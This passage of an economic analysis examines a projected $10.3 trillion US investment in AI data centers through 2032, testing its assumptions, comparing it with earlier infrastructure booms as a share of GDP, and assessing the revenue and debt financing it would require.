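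A nationwide standstill is an extreme case. About 40% of the US projects due in 2026 are at risk of finishing more than three months late, according to Delfineo's summary. If 40% of all construction slipped by exactly three months, the total would fall by $0.12 trillion. Patrizio (2026) reports a higher share at risk in *Up to 50% of data center capacity slated for 2026*. If half of all construction slipped by a full year, the total would fall by about $0.6 trillion.

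These reports usually measure delay against the developer's announced date, not the date assumed in the model. A campus announced for 2027 that opens in 2029 doesn't make the projection less accurate if Van Nieuwerburgh expected it to open in 2029.

If opening dates stay the same, slower construction raises the total because owners start paying earlier, so they spend more before 2033 on campuses that open after 2032. The rising schedule assumes that construction takes two years. Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (2026) gives typical build times of 12 to 18 months. A one-year construction time would lower the total by about $0.7 trillion, and 18 months would lower it by about half as much. Three years would raise it by $0.7 trillion.

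Slower construction can lower or raise the total. If a developer starts a campus on time but opens it late, it spreads the same payments over more years, and those that fall after 2032 aren't counted. If it starts early to meet a fixed opening date, it pays sooner, which can move payments from after 2032 into the total.

### Replacement equipment

The $10.3 trillion total appears to exclude the cost of replacement chips. The amount left out depends mainly on how long the equipment lasts and how much capacity opens early in the period.

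On the rising schedule, with the six-year equipment life Van Nieuwerburgh assumes, owners would replace the equipment from 2025 and 2026 before the end of 2032, at a cost of about $0.9 trillion in replacement-year prices. With a three-year life, they would replace that equipment twice and the equipment from 2027, 2028 and 2029 once, at a cost of $3.9 trillion. This is more than the effect of any single change in the table.

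The $3.9 trillion is an upper limit for these campuses, because some owners would keep their old chips running, leave a site partly empty or fill it with cheaper servers. But neither figure includes the data centers that opened before 2025, many of which will also need new equipment.

McKinsey expects capacity growth to slow after 2030, partly because companies will replace old components with more efficient chips instead of building new data centers. In that case, new capacity could fall well short of Van Nieuwerburgh's projection even if total investment stayed high. More of the money would go to existing sites, and less to construction, than he projects.

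### Which assumptions matter most

The ranking below leaves out replacement because whether to count it depends on what the total should include. The second ranking is a judgment based on how widely the published estimates differ and how much they concern the future.

| Assumption | Effect tested, $ trillion | Rank by effect | Rank by uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the pipeline completed | −1.7 to −4.0 | 1 | 1 |
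| Price of IT equipment | ±1.8 | 2 | 3 |
| Cost growth | −1.4 to +1.6 | 3 | 2 |
| One-year delay | −1.2 | 4 | 4 |
| Price of buildings | ±0.55 | 5 | 6 |
| Price of power infrastructure | +0.5 | 6 | 5 |

The completion rate comes first in both rankings because a pipeline of this size has no good precedent. The total could also be higher than projected. If the completion rate were 67%, scaling the total proportionally would bring it to $12.1 trillion.

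Cost growth is less certain than the current price of equipment because buyers can get a quote for a rack today but not for one in 2032. It affects the total less than the starting price does, mainly because its effect starts at zero in 2025 and takes years to build up. In a projection that ran to 2040, cost growth would probably affect the total more than the starting price.

The price of buildings is the most certain part of the calculation because there are many recent projects to compare. The price of power infrastructure is less certain, but a 100% error in it would change the total less than a 10% error in the price of everything else.

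### Low and high cases

The total falls to $6.7 trillion with a quarter less capacity and no cost growth, and rises to $14.9 trillion with a quarter more capacity and 8% cost growth. The low case multiplies the 27.3 GW by 0.75 and uses the price factors for 0% growth, while the high case multiplies it by 1.25 and uses the factors for 8%. The high case is further from $10.3 trillion because the higher price also applies to the extra capacity.

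If the price of IT equipment also changed by 25% in the same direction, the range would widen to $5.6–17.4 trillion. That range is too wide to be of much use, because the total would reach either end only if three large errors all pushed it the same way.

The errors are related, but if they were unrelated, some would probably cancel out. The usual way to combine unrelated errors is to take the square root of the sum of their squares. The errors here are $2.6 trillion for a quarter of capacity, $1.8 trillion for IT equipment, about $1.5 trillion for cost growth, $0.55 trillion for buildings and $0.5 trillion for power. Simple addition gives $6.9 trillion, but the square-root rule gives about $3.5 trillion, which puts total spending at roughly $6.8–13.8 trillion. This range is not a statistical confidence interval, since the sizes of the errors are illustrative.

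### Assumptions that move together

Demand for AI moves price and quantity in the same direction. If demand is strong, developers finish more campuses and compete harder for chips, electricians and transformers, which raises prices. According to Slashdot's summary of a Wall Street Journal report, the buildout is already raising the price of labor, electricity and commercial real estate. The high case's assumptions about price and quantity could therefore both come true if the boom continues.

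The assumptions in the low case also fit together, because in a slump developers would abandon sites, chip makers would lose the power to raise prices, and lenders would hold back money for the remaining campuses. In Columbia Business School's *The data center dilemma*, Van Nieuwerburgh says "It's very hard to get the timing right with these big buildouts" and warns that excitement and too much debt often end with some investments going bust. In the March draft, he describes how the effects of a fall in AI demand could spread from model developers to their landlords and investors.

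A shortage can leave total spending about the same even though less gets built, because it also raises prices. If a disruption at TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most advanced AI chips, raised the cost of IT equipment by 25% and cut capacity by 15%, builders would still spend about $10.3 trillion.

Scarce power has a similar effect. Van Nieuwerburgh's March slides group long waits for power with chip bottlenecks, cost overruns and local resistance, and these problems tend to occur at the same sites. A campus that can't get a grid connection may have to buy its own turbines and move to a remote area where labor costs more. Gas plant and data center projects can also fail together. Thomas expects only 20–25% of the gas plants now planned to operate, and notes that many are linked to uncertain data center projects.

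Suppose a power shortage stopped construction for a year, doubled the cost of power infrastructure and made buildings 20% more expensive. The delay alone would lower the total to $9.1 trillion, but the higher prices would raise it to $10.0 trillion. Owners short of power would also have more reason to put efficient new chips in their older sites. Doing so in 10 GW of those sites would return spending to about $10.3 trillion, even though 23 GW less new capacity would be open by 2032.

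## The share of GDP and the comparison with earlier investment booms

For average spending of $1.29 trillion a year to equal 3.63% of GDP, nominal GDP must average about $35.5 trillion from 2025 through 2032. A GDP of $30.8 trillion in 2025, growing 4% a year, gives exactly that average. (Apart from the results attributed to Van Nieuwerburgh and other sources, the calculations in this section are reconstructions.)

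Two other results support these inputs. According to 许's translation of the podcast interview, Van Nieuwerburgh said that 5% annual nominal growth would lower the share to about 3.5%, and that one percentage point either way made little difference. Growth of 5% from $30.8 trillion gives 3.50%, so his central case is probably one point lower, at 4%. His March draft used 5% growth and put total spending of $8.2 trillion at 2.8% of GDP. Allowing for rounding, that implies a 2025 GDP between $30.1 trillion and $31.2 trillion.

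If GDP grows 4% a year, it keeps pace with the model's cost per gigawatt. Buying 27.3 GW a year, the even pace that produces $10.3 trillion, would then take 3.63% of GDP in both 2025 and 2032. Inflation that raised all prices equally would therefore leave the share unchanged. The share rises only if the cost per gigawatt grows faster than GDP or if builders buy more gigawatts a year.

Builders will probably buy more each year. On the rising schedule worked out earlier, spending climbs from 1.8% of GDP in 2025 to 3.3% in 2028 and 5.2% in 2032. The yearly shares average 3.5%, slightly below 3.63%, because the largest sums fall in years when GDP is also largest.

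### Faster economic growth

| Nominal GDP growth a year | Average GDP, $ trillion | Spending as a share of GDP |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 34.2 | 3.76% |
| 4% | 35.5 | 3.63% |
| 5% | 36.8 | 3.50% |
| 7% | 39.5 | 3.26% |
| 9% | 42.5 | 3.03% |

An extra percentage point of annual growth has little effect because it builds up slowly, raising average GDP over the eight years by only about 3.5%.

Van Nieuwerburgh also tested an AI productivity boom in which real GDP, meaning GDP adjusted for inflation, grows 4% a year. He said the share would fall to about 3%. With 3% inflation, nominal growth would be 7% and the share about 3.3%, so he was probably rounding. The share would fall to 3.0% only if nominal GDP grew more than 9% a year.

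Most forecasts of AI's effect on growth are far below 4%. *AI and GDP Great Unlock on the Horizon* (Cook, 2026), an investor presentation, cites a Goldman Sachs projection that AI will add roughly 0.3 percentage points a year through the early 2030s. That would lower the share from 3.63% to 3.59%. The gains may also come too late to affect the share much. *The AI Buildout and the Economy* (Soto, Thieu and Allen, 2026), a Federal Reserve staff note, describes the usual sequence for such technologies, in which capabilities improve and costs fall, companies then invest and adopt, and national productivity rises measurably only after that.

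The effect could be much larger. In *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, Wachter and Wachter (2026) estimate that AI could add 5 to 58 percentage points to cumulative GDP growth by 2030. If growth continued at the same pace through 2032, $10.3 trillion would be about 3.5% of GDP under the low growth estimate and 2.7% under the high one. But spending would be unlikely to stay at $10.3 trillion in an economy growing that fast, since companies would want far more computing.

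### Why the March draft had 2.8%

The share rose by 0.84 percentage points, from 2.79% (before rounding) in March to 3.63% in September. Slower assumed GDP growth accounts for 0.10 points of the increase, and the larger spending total accounts for the other 0.74.

The March share was also too low because Van Nieuwerburgh kept the price of a campus fixed for eight years but divided the spending by a GDP that grew with inflation. If he had raised the campus price by 4% a year, the March plans would have come to 3.2% of GDP.

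The October version's share appears to be 3.22% of GDP. Tiarsmith (2026) pairs that figure with a total of $9 trillion in *By 1873, The Railroad Boom Had Built Some Of The Largest Fortunes*. On the September version's GDP path, $9 trillion would be 3.17%. Slightly slower GDP growth in the October version would explain the difference.

### The earlier booms in both drafts

Van Nieuwerburgh changed the historical figures as well.

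| Investment boom | March draft | September draft |
|---|---|---|
| Canals | not included | 0.66% |
| Railroads | 2.4% (1865–1890) | 2.24% (1870–1890) |
| Electrification | 1.1% (1905–1925) | about 0.5% |
| Highways | 1.6% (1956–1973) | about 1.1% (1950s) |
| Telecoms and fiber | 0.8% (1996–2003) | 1.10% (1996–2003) |
| AI (2025–2032) | 2.8% | 3.63% |

The September figures for railroads and telecoms, and the periods they cover, come from EconoTimes. The other figures come from the podcast interview, in which Van Nieuwerburgh gave no dates for canals or electrification.

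New dates can't explain all the changes. The telecom period is the same in both drafts, yet its share of GDP rose by more than a third, so he must have used different data or counted different kinds of equipment. He also cut the first five years from the railroad period. If that were the only change, railroad investment would have had to average about 3.1% of GDP in 1865–1869, well above the average for the following two decades. That is unlikely, because companies laid much less track in the late 1860s than in the early 1870s or the 1880s, so he probably changed the railroad data too.

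The shorter period could matter more for highways. Congress funded the interstate system in 1956, and most of the construction came in the 1960s and later, so an average for the 1950s would mainly reflect other roads. He may also have been speaking loosely, since he was answering quickly in an interview. The electrification share fell by half, which could be due to the period, the data or both.

The revisions make AI look more exceptional, mostly because the AI projection went up. AI's projected share of GDP was 17% higher than the railroads' in the March version and 62% higher in the September version. With the March railroad figure, the September lead would still be 51%. On the podcast, Van Nieuwerburgh put the lead at about 50%, which is below the September figure and closer to the 44% in the October version.

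The AI buildout would match the railroads' 2.24% of GDP if spending totaled about $6.4 trillion. Most of the single changes tested earlier leave the total above that amount, but a completion rate of 35% could lower it to about $6.4 trillion.

### What the railroad figure leaves out

In the interview, Van Nieuwerburgh cautioned that the historical estimates do not all use the same basis and that some of the periods are very distant. Official US GDP statistics begin in 1929, so economic historians have had to estimate both investment and output for the canal and railroad eras. He thinks the railroad figure may be slightly too low because it excludes locomotives and passenger and freight cars.

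The omission affects the comparison more than "slightly", because the AI figure includes computers, the equivalent of the trains. Buildings and power infrastructure make up about a third of the $10.3 trillion, or 1.2% of GDP a year. If track without trains is comparable to data centers without computers, the AI buildout is about half as large as the railroad boom relative to GDP.

That comparison is unfair to AI. A data center is useless without chips, which account for most of its cost, while much of a railroad's cost was in the line itself. It would be better to add the trains to the railroad figure. They would have to add 1.39 percentage points, or 62% of the investment already counted, for railroads to match AI's 3.63%. If Van Nieuwerburgh is right that the railroad figure is only slightly understated, AI's share is still larger.

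Dollar totals are a poor way to compare these booms because the US economy was much smaller when the railroads were built. Henderson (2026), in *Data centers are now the largest financial bet in US history*, puts the cost of the railroads at about $173 billion in today's money over 20 years, which is less than 2% of $10.3 trillion. But that spending was 2.24% of GDP, which implies an economy of about $390 billion a year, roughly one-eightieth the size of today's.

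### Averages, peaks and length

The railroad average covers 21 years, while the AI average covers eight. Multiplying each average share of GDP by its number of years puts total spending at roughly 47% of one year's GDP for railroads and 29% for the projected AI buildout.

Globes' *הקמת תשתיות ה-AI הופכת להימור הכלכלי הגדול בתולדות ארה"ב* (2026), a Hebrew version of a Wall Street Journal article, describes investment in data centers as greater than investment in canals, railroads and the electric grid combined. The September shares for those three booms add up to 3.4%, just under AI's 3.63%. But this sum combines yearly averages from different eras and ignores how long each boom lasted.

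A long average also hides the busiest years. Van Nieuwerburgh noted that railroad investment passed 4% of GDP in some years, so the railroads' best eight years must have averaged well over 2.24%. An article from Columbia Business School describes his earlier 2.8% figure for AI as larger than the railroad boom "at its peak", but railroad investment was higher than that in those individual years. Cook's presentation quotes an argument that AI spending, then just under 1% of GDP, was not excessive because earlier technologies had peaked at 2–5%. This compares AI spending at the time with the peaks of earlier technologies, though AI spending may be far from its own peak. On the rising schedule, it would pass 5% of GDP in 2032.

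The most serious difference is that the historical averages include the busts. The railroad period includes the crash of 1873, which Tiarsmith says bankrupted more than 100 railroads and began a five-year depression. The telecom period runs to 2003, well after that boom collapsed. Van Nieuwerburgh's AI average includes no slump, although he warns in the same paper that one could happen. If spending followed the rising schedule through 2028, then fell by half and stayed there, the total would be $5.7 trillion, or 2.0% of GDP. That is less than the railroads' share, before allowing for any damage to GDP.

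As a share of GDP, AI spending so far has been smaller than several of the earlier booms, and it ranks first only in the projected years. Juniewicz (2026) of Epoch AI estimates in *The AI boom has doubled computing infrastructure's share of US GDP* that AI infrastructure took about 0.8% of GDP in the first quarter of 2026. This is more than the September averages for canals and electrification, less than those for highways and telecoms, and about a third of the average for railroads.

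### Short-lived chips and long-lived track

Railroad embankments, tunnels and bridges from the 1870s could carry trains for generations, although the rails and wooden ties wore out. About two-thirds of the AI spending goes to computing equipment, which may stay useful for six years, as Van Nieuwerburgh assumes, or for only two or three, as Chicago Booth warned.

After depreciation, the $10.3 trillion of spending would leave assets worth about $6.3 trillion at the end of 2032, or about $4.8 trillion if equipment lasts three years. Both estimates assume that spending follows the rising schedule, that each asset loses value evenly from the time of purchase, and that buildings and power infrastructure last 20 years. Equipment accounts for most of the loss. The $7.0 trillion of equipment purchases would leave $3.5 trillion of value in the first case and $2.0 trillion in the second.

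This does not affect the 3.63%, because investors have to find the full $10.3 trillion however long the assets last. But it weakens the argument that an AI bust would leave the country with something useful, as bankrupt railroads did. The sites, buildings and grid connections would still be useful, but the chips would lose much of their value before a new owner found a use for them.

### Why the spending does not add 3.63% to GDP

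Henderson writes that railroads "created" more than 2% of the nation's output. That wording confuses spending with production, and the difference is especially large for AI. GDP measures what a country produces. It is the sum of consumption, investment, government purchases and exports, minus imports. If a company spends $4 million on a rack that is entirely imported, investment and imports both rise by $4 million, and GDP stays the same.

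Most high-tech hardware in US data centers comes from abroad, according to the World Economic Forum's *How data centres and AI are becoming a new engine of growth* (2025). The exact share matters a great deal:

- If imports made up half the value of the computing equipment, spending of 3.63% of GDP would correspond to domestic production of about 2.4%.
- At three-quarters, domestic production would be about 1.8%.
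- If all of it came from abroad, only the buildings and power infrastructure would remain, at about 1.2%.

The first two cases are more realistic than the third. Nvidia designs its chips in the United States, and part of the price of a rack goes to Nvidia's profit and American engineers' wages. How much of that appears in US GDP depends on the hardware's import price and on how statisticians treat the design work. The IMF's *AI Can Lift Global Growth* (2026) notes that the national accounts treat semiconductors as ordinary components, not as carriers of intellectual property. The article concludes that GDP data overstate AI's immediate contribution, because they include the huge capital outlays, and understate its wider effect, because they miss the productivity gains that spread to other businesses.

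AI investment adds to GDP growth only when it rises, so it can be a large share of GDP and still contribute little to growth. If it is $1 trillion this year and $1 trillion next year, it contributes nothing to growth in the second year. On the rising schedule, spending increases by about $180 billion between 2025 and 2026, or 0.6% of GDP. If half of that increase went on imports, it would add about 0.3 percentage points to growth in 2026. A later fall in spending would subtract from growth, even if spending stayed very high by historical standards.

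Some of the domestic production also replaces other production. An electrician who wires a data center can't wire an apartment building on the same day. According to Slashdot's summary, the Wall Street Journal reports that the buildout is reducing construction of new houses and apartments. So the net addition to GDP is even smaller, unless the economy has idle workers and equipment.

### Did AI account for all US growth in late 2025?

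In the March draft, Van Nieuwerburgh wrote that AI infrastructure investment made up "essentially all" of US GDP growth in the fourth quarter of 2025. Hill (2025), in *Data center investment drives US economy growth*, reports a calculation by the Harvard economist Jason Furman that information processing equipment and software accounted for 92% of GDP growth in the first half of that year. Excluding those categories, GDP grew at an annual rate of only 0.1%.

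Furman's category is much broader than AI. It includes ordinary office computers and business software, and makes up 4% of GDP, five times Juniewicz's estimate for AI infrastructure. Furman also warned against concluding that the economy would not have grown without the boom. Interest rates would probably have been lower, for example, which would have encouraged other spending. He guessed, very roughly, that such effects might have replaced about half of the lost growth.

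The World Economic Forum estimates that data centers and related technology accounted for four-fifths of the growth in private domestic demand between January and June 2025. Private domestic demand includes consumer spending and private investment but doesn't subtract imports, so the estimate doesn't measure how much of GDP growth came from AI.

The March claim can be roughly tested against Juniewicz's estimate. AI infrastructure spending rose from almost nothing before 2023 to 0.8% of GDP in early 2026, an average increase of about 0.25% of GDP a year. Even if half of the total increase came in the last 12 months, it would have added only 0.4 percentage points to annual growth before subtracting imports. That is at most a fifth of growth in an economy growing 2% a year.

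The claim could still be true of a single weak quarter. The federal government was shut down for nearly half of the fourth quarter of 2025, which held growth down, and when growth is very low, a modest contribution from AI can equal all of it. In that case the claim reflects the weakness of the rest of the economy more than the size of AI investment. It also depends on counting imported chips as American growth. A more defensible version is that AI was one of the largest sources of growth in US investment in late 2025, but contributed much less to GDP than the amount of news coverage suggested. Van Nieuwerburgh left the claim out of the introduction to the September draft, where he compares AI only with earlier booms.

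## Checks against current spending, other forecasts and the revenue required

Companies have already spent most of the money for 2025 and 2026, so those years are a first test of the $10.3 trillion. The five hyperscalers' capital expenditure was more than $400 billion in 2025, and Van Nieuwerburgh projects more than $800 billion for 2026. If that $1.2 trillion stood for all US spending on AI infrastructure, $9.1 trillion would remain for 2027–2032, or about $1.5 trillion a year. (Calculations without a named source in this section are reconstructions.)

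An average of $1.5 trillion a year is nearly twice the 2026 amount, but spending could reach that average by growing 19% a year. The hyperscalers' capital expenditure has recently grown faster than that, by about a third a year from 2020 to 2025, and was on course to double in 2026.

### Spending inside the United States

The match is loose because the hyperscalers' $1.2 trillion includes foreign and non-AI spending and omits campuses that other companies own. Goldman Sachs's estimate of AI investment within the United States, whoever pays for it, is a better starting point. It is $581 billion for 2026, about 1.8% of GDP, according to *美国AI投资热潮下的“内贷危机”* (2026), an article in the Chinese financial outlet Yicai. That is about a fifth below the $740 billion for that year in the rising schedule worked out earlier. Juniewicz's estimate of 0.8% of GDP is lower still, though it covers only the first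 quarter of a year in which spending was climbing fast.

With a lower starting point, spending must grow faster to reach $10.3 trillion. If US spending doubled in 2026, as the hyperscalers' spending was due to, it would have been about $290 billion in 2025. Spending would then have to grow 29% a year from Goldman's 2026 figure, rather than 19%, and would reach $2.7 trillion in 2032, or 6.7% of GDP. The increase in 2032 alone would be larger than Goldman's forecast for all of 2026. Spending so far doesn't contradict the projection, but it is further behind than the hyperscalers' totals suggest.

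Yicai reports that Meta's latest guidance for its 2026 capital expenditure is $135–145 billion, a little over a sixth of the $800 billion. If Meta spent all of it on American AI campuses, it could buy just over 3 GW at the model's 2026 price of $42.6 billion per gigawatt. Under the rising schedule, all builders together would have to add about 17 GW that year. Meta is also running short of the internal cash it would need to build much faster. The rating agency S&P forecasts that Meta's spending will exceed its operating cash flow by $71 billion in 2027, and on October 30 S&P changed its outlook on Meta's credit rating to negative.

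### Other forecasts on the same footing

Several other forecasts are also in the trillions, but they cover different regions and periods. In the March draft, Van Nieuwerburgh cites Morgan Stanley's forecast of $2.9 trillion for the hyperscalers' additional computing needs from 2025 through 2028. He also cites McKinsey's *The Cost of Compute* (2025), which estimates that the world will need to invest about $7 trillion in data centers through 2030, including those for ordinary computing. The investment firm Brookfield also forecasts $7 trillion, but for AI infrastructure worldwide over ten years. Revell (2026) reports in *AI infrastructure investment projected to top $31T by 2050* that the accounting firm PwC forecasts $31.6 trillion worldwide through 2050, with nearly half of it in the United States.

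In the table, half of all worldwide spending is assumed to be in the United States, which is close to PwC's figure for the US share. The last column gives the average from the rising schedule for the same years. For Brookfield and PwC, it gives the average for 2025–2032, because Van Nieuwerburgh's projection ends in 2032.

| Forecast | Total, $ trillion | Region and period | US spending a year, $ billion | Rising schedule, $ billion a year |
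|---|---|---|---|---|
| Morgan Stanley | 2.9 | Worldwide, 2025–2028 | 360 | 840 |
| McKinsey | 7 | Worldwide, 2025–2030 | 580 | 1,060 |
| Brookfield | 7 | Worldwide, ten years | 350 | 1,290 |
| PwC | 31.6 | Worldwide, through 2050 | 600 | 1,290 |
| Goldman Sachs | 0.58 | United States, 2026 | 581 | 740 |

All five forecasts are below Van Nieuwerburgh's projection, but some of the difference is due to their age. In August 2025, Morgan Stanley forecast $2.9 trillion for 2025 through 2028. The hyperscalers' spending in 2025 and 2026 adds up to more than 40% of that, which leaves $1.7 trillion for 2027 and 2028. That is about $850 billion a year, hardly more than in 2026, so Morgan Stanley would probably forecast a higher number today.

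McKinsey's forecast is older still, from April 2025. It would match the rising schedule only if about 90% of its $7 trillion went to the United States, which is hard to believe because the total is worldwide and includes ordinary data centers. Brookfield forecasts an even slower pace, but its forecast also dates from 2025.

PwC's forecast was published in September 2026, so its age doesn't explain the gap. It projects that worldwide data center spending will rise to $1.8 trillion a year by 2050, while the rising schedule reaches $2.1 trillion a year in the United States alone by 2032. Inflation explains little of the difference, because even without cost growth Van Nieuwerburgh's projection averages about $1.1 trillion a year, nearly twice PwC's pace for the United States.

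PwC and Van Nieuwerburgh disagree about how much the country will build, not just when, unless chips start to last far longer. If the US spent $10.3 trillion by 2032, only about $5 trillion of PwC's projected US spending would be left for the next 18 years. That is roughly what it would cost, at 2025 prices, to replace the computing equipment in 183 GW once.

Goldman's estimate for 2026 is the closest to Van Nieuwerburgh's path, but it covers only one year and is of little use for checking his 2032 figure. The Federal Reserve economists project $360–930 billion a year by the end of 2027, and only the very top of that range reaches Van Nieuwerburgh's figure for that year.

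### The revenue behind a 10% return

Builders will keep spending only if they expect customers to pay for the computing. Schneider (2026) reports in *Financing of historic AI buildout raises systemic risks in US, researcher says* (Reuters) that Van Nieuwerburgh calculates the AI industry must earn about $3.7 trillion a year by 2032 to produce the return investors expect. Brown puts that return at 10% and the revenue at roughly 9% of GDP. That percentage is consistent with a GDP of $40.5 trillion in 2032, the level it would reach with 4% annual growth.

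The return and the lives of the assets determine how much of the original cost the owners must recover each year. For an asset that lasts *n* years and earns a return *r*, the standard formula is:

yearly recovery per dollar invested = r ÷ (1 − (1 + r)^−n)

At 10%, equipment that lasts six years must bring in 23.0 cents a year for every dollar it cost, and a building that lasts 20 years must bring in 11.7 cents. With equipment at 68% of the cost, the weighted average is 19.37 cents, the rate already given for a six-year equipment life.

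Applied to $10.3 trillion, the rate gives only $2.0 trillion a year, so something else must make up the other $1.7 trillion. Electricity for 183 GW would cost about $240 billion a year at the high price Bernstein uses, and staff and repairs would add to that. Most of the rest probably covers AI companies' own costs, such as research and sales, because their customers have to pay for those as well as for the data centers.

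He may instead have assumed that the chips last three years. Owners would then need to recover $3.2 trillion a year, leaving $0.5 trillion for running costs, which looks more plausible for a data center alone. But the October version fits a six-year life better. It has nearly $9 trillion of investment, 188 GW of capacity and a revenue requirement of $3.55 trillion, according to EconoTimes. If the other costs rise in proportion to capacity, the requirement would be $3.5 trillion with a six-year life and $3.3 trillion with a three-year life.

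In that case, the $3.7 trillion requirement applies to equipment with a fairly long life. If the chips stopped being worth running after three years, the AI industry would need about $4.9 trillion a year in revenue, or 12% of GDP in 2032.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic earn now

Van Nieuwerburgh compares the $3.7 trillion with the combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, the two largest independent developers of AI models. He puts that revenue at around $100 billion a year. It would have to increase 37-fold in six years, or by about 83% a year, which he rounds to 80%.

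Both companies have grown faster than that. Anthropic's annualized revenue (recent revenue scaled to a full year) grew more than fivefold in the first five months of 2026, from about $9 billion to over $47 billion, according to Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026). Its third-quarter revenue was $16.96 billion, about 12 times as much as a year earlier, Yicai reports. That is an annual rate of $68 billion, though the company still made an operating loss of $567 million. OpenAI's annualized revenue had passed $25 billion by February. It was about $50 billion at the end of November, roughly the same as two months earlier, according to Fortune's summary of a Wall Street Journal report.

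Together that makes about $118 billion, which lowers the growth needed to reach $3.7 trillion only to 78% a year. The two companies also count revenue differently. Axios reported in October that Anthropic includes sales through partners in full, a method that would add about $20 billion to OpenAI's total. Even with that added, the required growth is 73% a year.

The revenue growth would be hardest to achieve in the last years. If revenue grew at a constant rate from $100 billion, it would reach about $0.6 trillion in 2029 and $2.0 trillion in 2031. It would then have to rise by $1.7 trillion in 2032 alone, or about 4% of that year's GDP. A small company can multiply its revenue by 12 because its new customers need to redirect only a tiny part of their budgets. In 2032, customers would have to divert a great deal of money from other spending, or AI would have to make the economy considerably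 larger.

Falling prices make it harder to reach the required revenue. The OECD, an organization of mostly rich countries, found that the price of text models, adjusted for quality, fell by nearly 80% between January 2024 and April 2026, according to Yicai. At that rate, prices roughly halve every year, and customers must use about 3.7 times as much AI each year for revenue to grow by 80%. Lower prices also attract new uses, so a slower fall in prices wouldn't necessarily increase revenue.

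The 80% figure is nonetheless too pessimistic in one respect, because it compares the revenue the whole industry needs with the revenue of two companies. Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta also earn money from AI, through cloud services and better-targeted advertising, and their data centers are a large part of the projected spending. If the industry's starting point were $300 billion (an illustrative number), revenue would have to grow 52% a year. Adding up the companies' reported revenue would overstate that starting point, though. When a customer pays Anthropic and Anthropic pays Google for computing, both companies count the same dollar as revenue.

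The deadline may also be too strict. A campus that opens in late 2032 can't earn a full year's revenue by the end of that year, and EconoTimes describes the October requirement as the "mature" need. If the deadline were 2034, revenue would need to grow 57% a year to go from $100 billion to $3.7 trillion. Owners would earn less than 10% in the meantime and would have to make up the difference later, when their chips were older.

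The research firm Gartner expects revenue to fall short even sooner. It calculates that US AI data centers must bring in a cumulative $8.5 trillion by 2030 to cover their costs and earn 12% on the invested capital, but expects less than $3.6 trillion, according to Yicai. Revenue of $3.6 trillion would still exceed the total of about $2.3 trillion that OpenAI and Anthropic would take in from 2026 through 2030 on Van Nieuwerburgh's steep growth path. The industry could therefore grow very quickly and still not earn investors a 12% return.

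### Why borrowing matters

A company that funds construction from its operating cash flow can stop when demand falls short, and its shareholders bear the loss. Once spending exceeds that cash flow, the company has to draw down its savings, sell shares or borrow. Lenders expect their payments whether or not customers arrive, so weak demand can lead a company that has borrowed to default. A company that relies on outside investors can also build only as fast as they will fund it.

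Meta's Hyperion campus shows how the hyperscalers borrow without appearing to. Beignet, the venture that owns the campus, raised $27 billion of debt against about $30 billion of assets, so debt pays for about 90% of it. Meta's own debt was 25% of its capital, at book value, at the end of 2025. Standard & Poor's rated Beignet's debt A+, one notch below Meta's, because Meta is the sole tenant and its payments support the debt.

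Meta signed five consecutive four-year leases, which run from 2029 to 2049, and it can leave at the end of any of them. If it does, the venture sells the part of the campus that Meta gives up, and Meta pays any shortfall below a guaranteed minimum price. With this guarantee, the lenders get something close to a 20-year commitment.

Neither the later leases nor the guarantee is on Meta's balance sheet. In the podcast interview, according to 许's translation, Van Nieuwerburgh said that US accounting rules require a company to record such an obligation only if it is at least 70% likely to have to pay. Meta must eventually either renew the leases or honor the guarantee, but neither outcome is likely enough by itself to meet the threshold. He calls this a "probability vacuum". Van Nieuwerburgh's March draft reports that the rating agency Moody's found about $970 billion of lease commitments among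 hyperscalers, $660 billion of it off their balance sheets.

Beignet's interest rate is at least one percentage point higher than Meta would probably have paid on its own bonds, which adds more than $5 billion in interest over the life of the debt. Van Nieuwerburgh thinks Meta accepts this cost because investors value it as a software company, and heavy debts could make it look more like an infrastructure builder.

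Apart from Meta's promises, the lenders have little protection against losses. The venture's income is only about 1.15 times its debt payments, according to 许, so a 13% fall in income would leave just enough to cover them. The debt equals 90% of the assets' value, so a 10% fall in that value would wipe out the owners' equity, and the lenders would bear any further loss.

Morgan Stanley expects debt to cover about 40% of the $2.9 trillion of spending it forecasts. Some $800 billion would come from private credit funds, which lend investors' money directly to companies. Corporate bonds would provide about $200 billion and structured finance, in which banks package loans and sell them to investors, about $150 billion. If debt covered the same share of Van Nieuwerburgh's $10.3 trillion, it would total $4.1 trillion. That may be too high, because lenders prefer buildings to chips and chips make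 up a larger share of his total than of Morgan Stanley's. By comparison, he estimates that companies have already issued about $1.4 trillion of debt through structures of this kind, around half of it held by banks.

### Whether lenders will provide the money

Epoch AI argues that finance is unlikely to be the immediate limit on computing for the leading AI developers. It cites Anthropic, which announced a $50 billion infrastructure plan in November 2025, when its annualized revenue was below $9 billion. By August 2026, Epoch AI could trace nearly $50 billion of debt connected with the plan. Lenders arranged much of it before Anthropic's revenue rose sharply, so they were not simply reacting to that growth.

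The largest deal provides $34.5 billion for more than 1 GW of Google's AI chips (TPUs). A separate company borrows the money, buys the racks, leases them to Anthropic for five years and repays the lenders from Anthropic's payments. If Anthropic stops paying, Broadcom, which sells the hardware, covers most of the remaining loss on $30 billion of the debt. The main part of that protected debt pays 5.75% interest, and the unprotected $4.5 billion pays 8.5%. The gap reflects both Broadcom's promise and the protected lenders' right to be repaid first.

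A further $15.2 billion pays for data centers at five sites, with Google protecting the lenders against part of any losses. These deals can also be used to check Van Nieuwerburgh's prices. The chip debt is at most $34.5 billion per gigawatt, compared with a price of $33.6 billion per gigawatt of IT load in his model. The building debt is $10.6 million per megawatt of IT load, which is 68% of his combined price per megawatt for buildings and power and just below the 70–80% he expects lenders to provide.

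Epoch AI's case is convincing for the next year or two of Anthropic's growth but much weaker for the whole $10.3 trillion. The debt it traced is about 0.5% of that sum. The case also depends on suppliers being willing to take the risk. Broadcom and its financial partners want to support more than 20 GW of such projects through 2028. If those projects all used the terms of the first deal, Broadcom would be backing roughly $600 billion of debt. Lenders would surely question whether Broadcom could pay, particularly since a slump in AI would hurt its sales at the same time.

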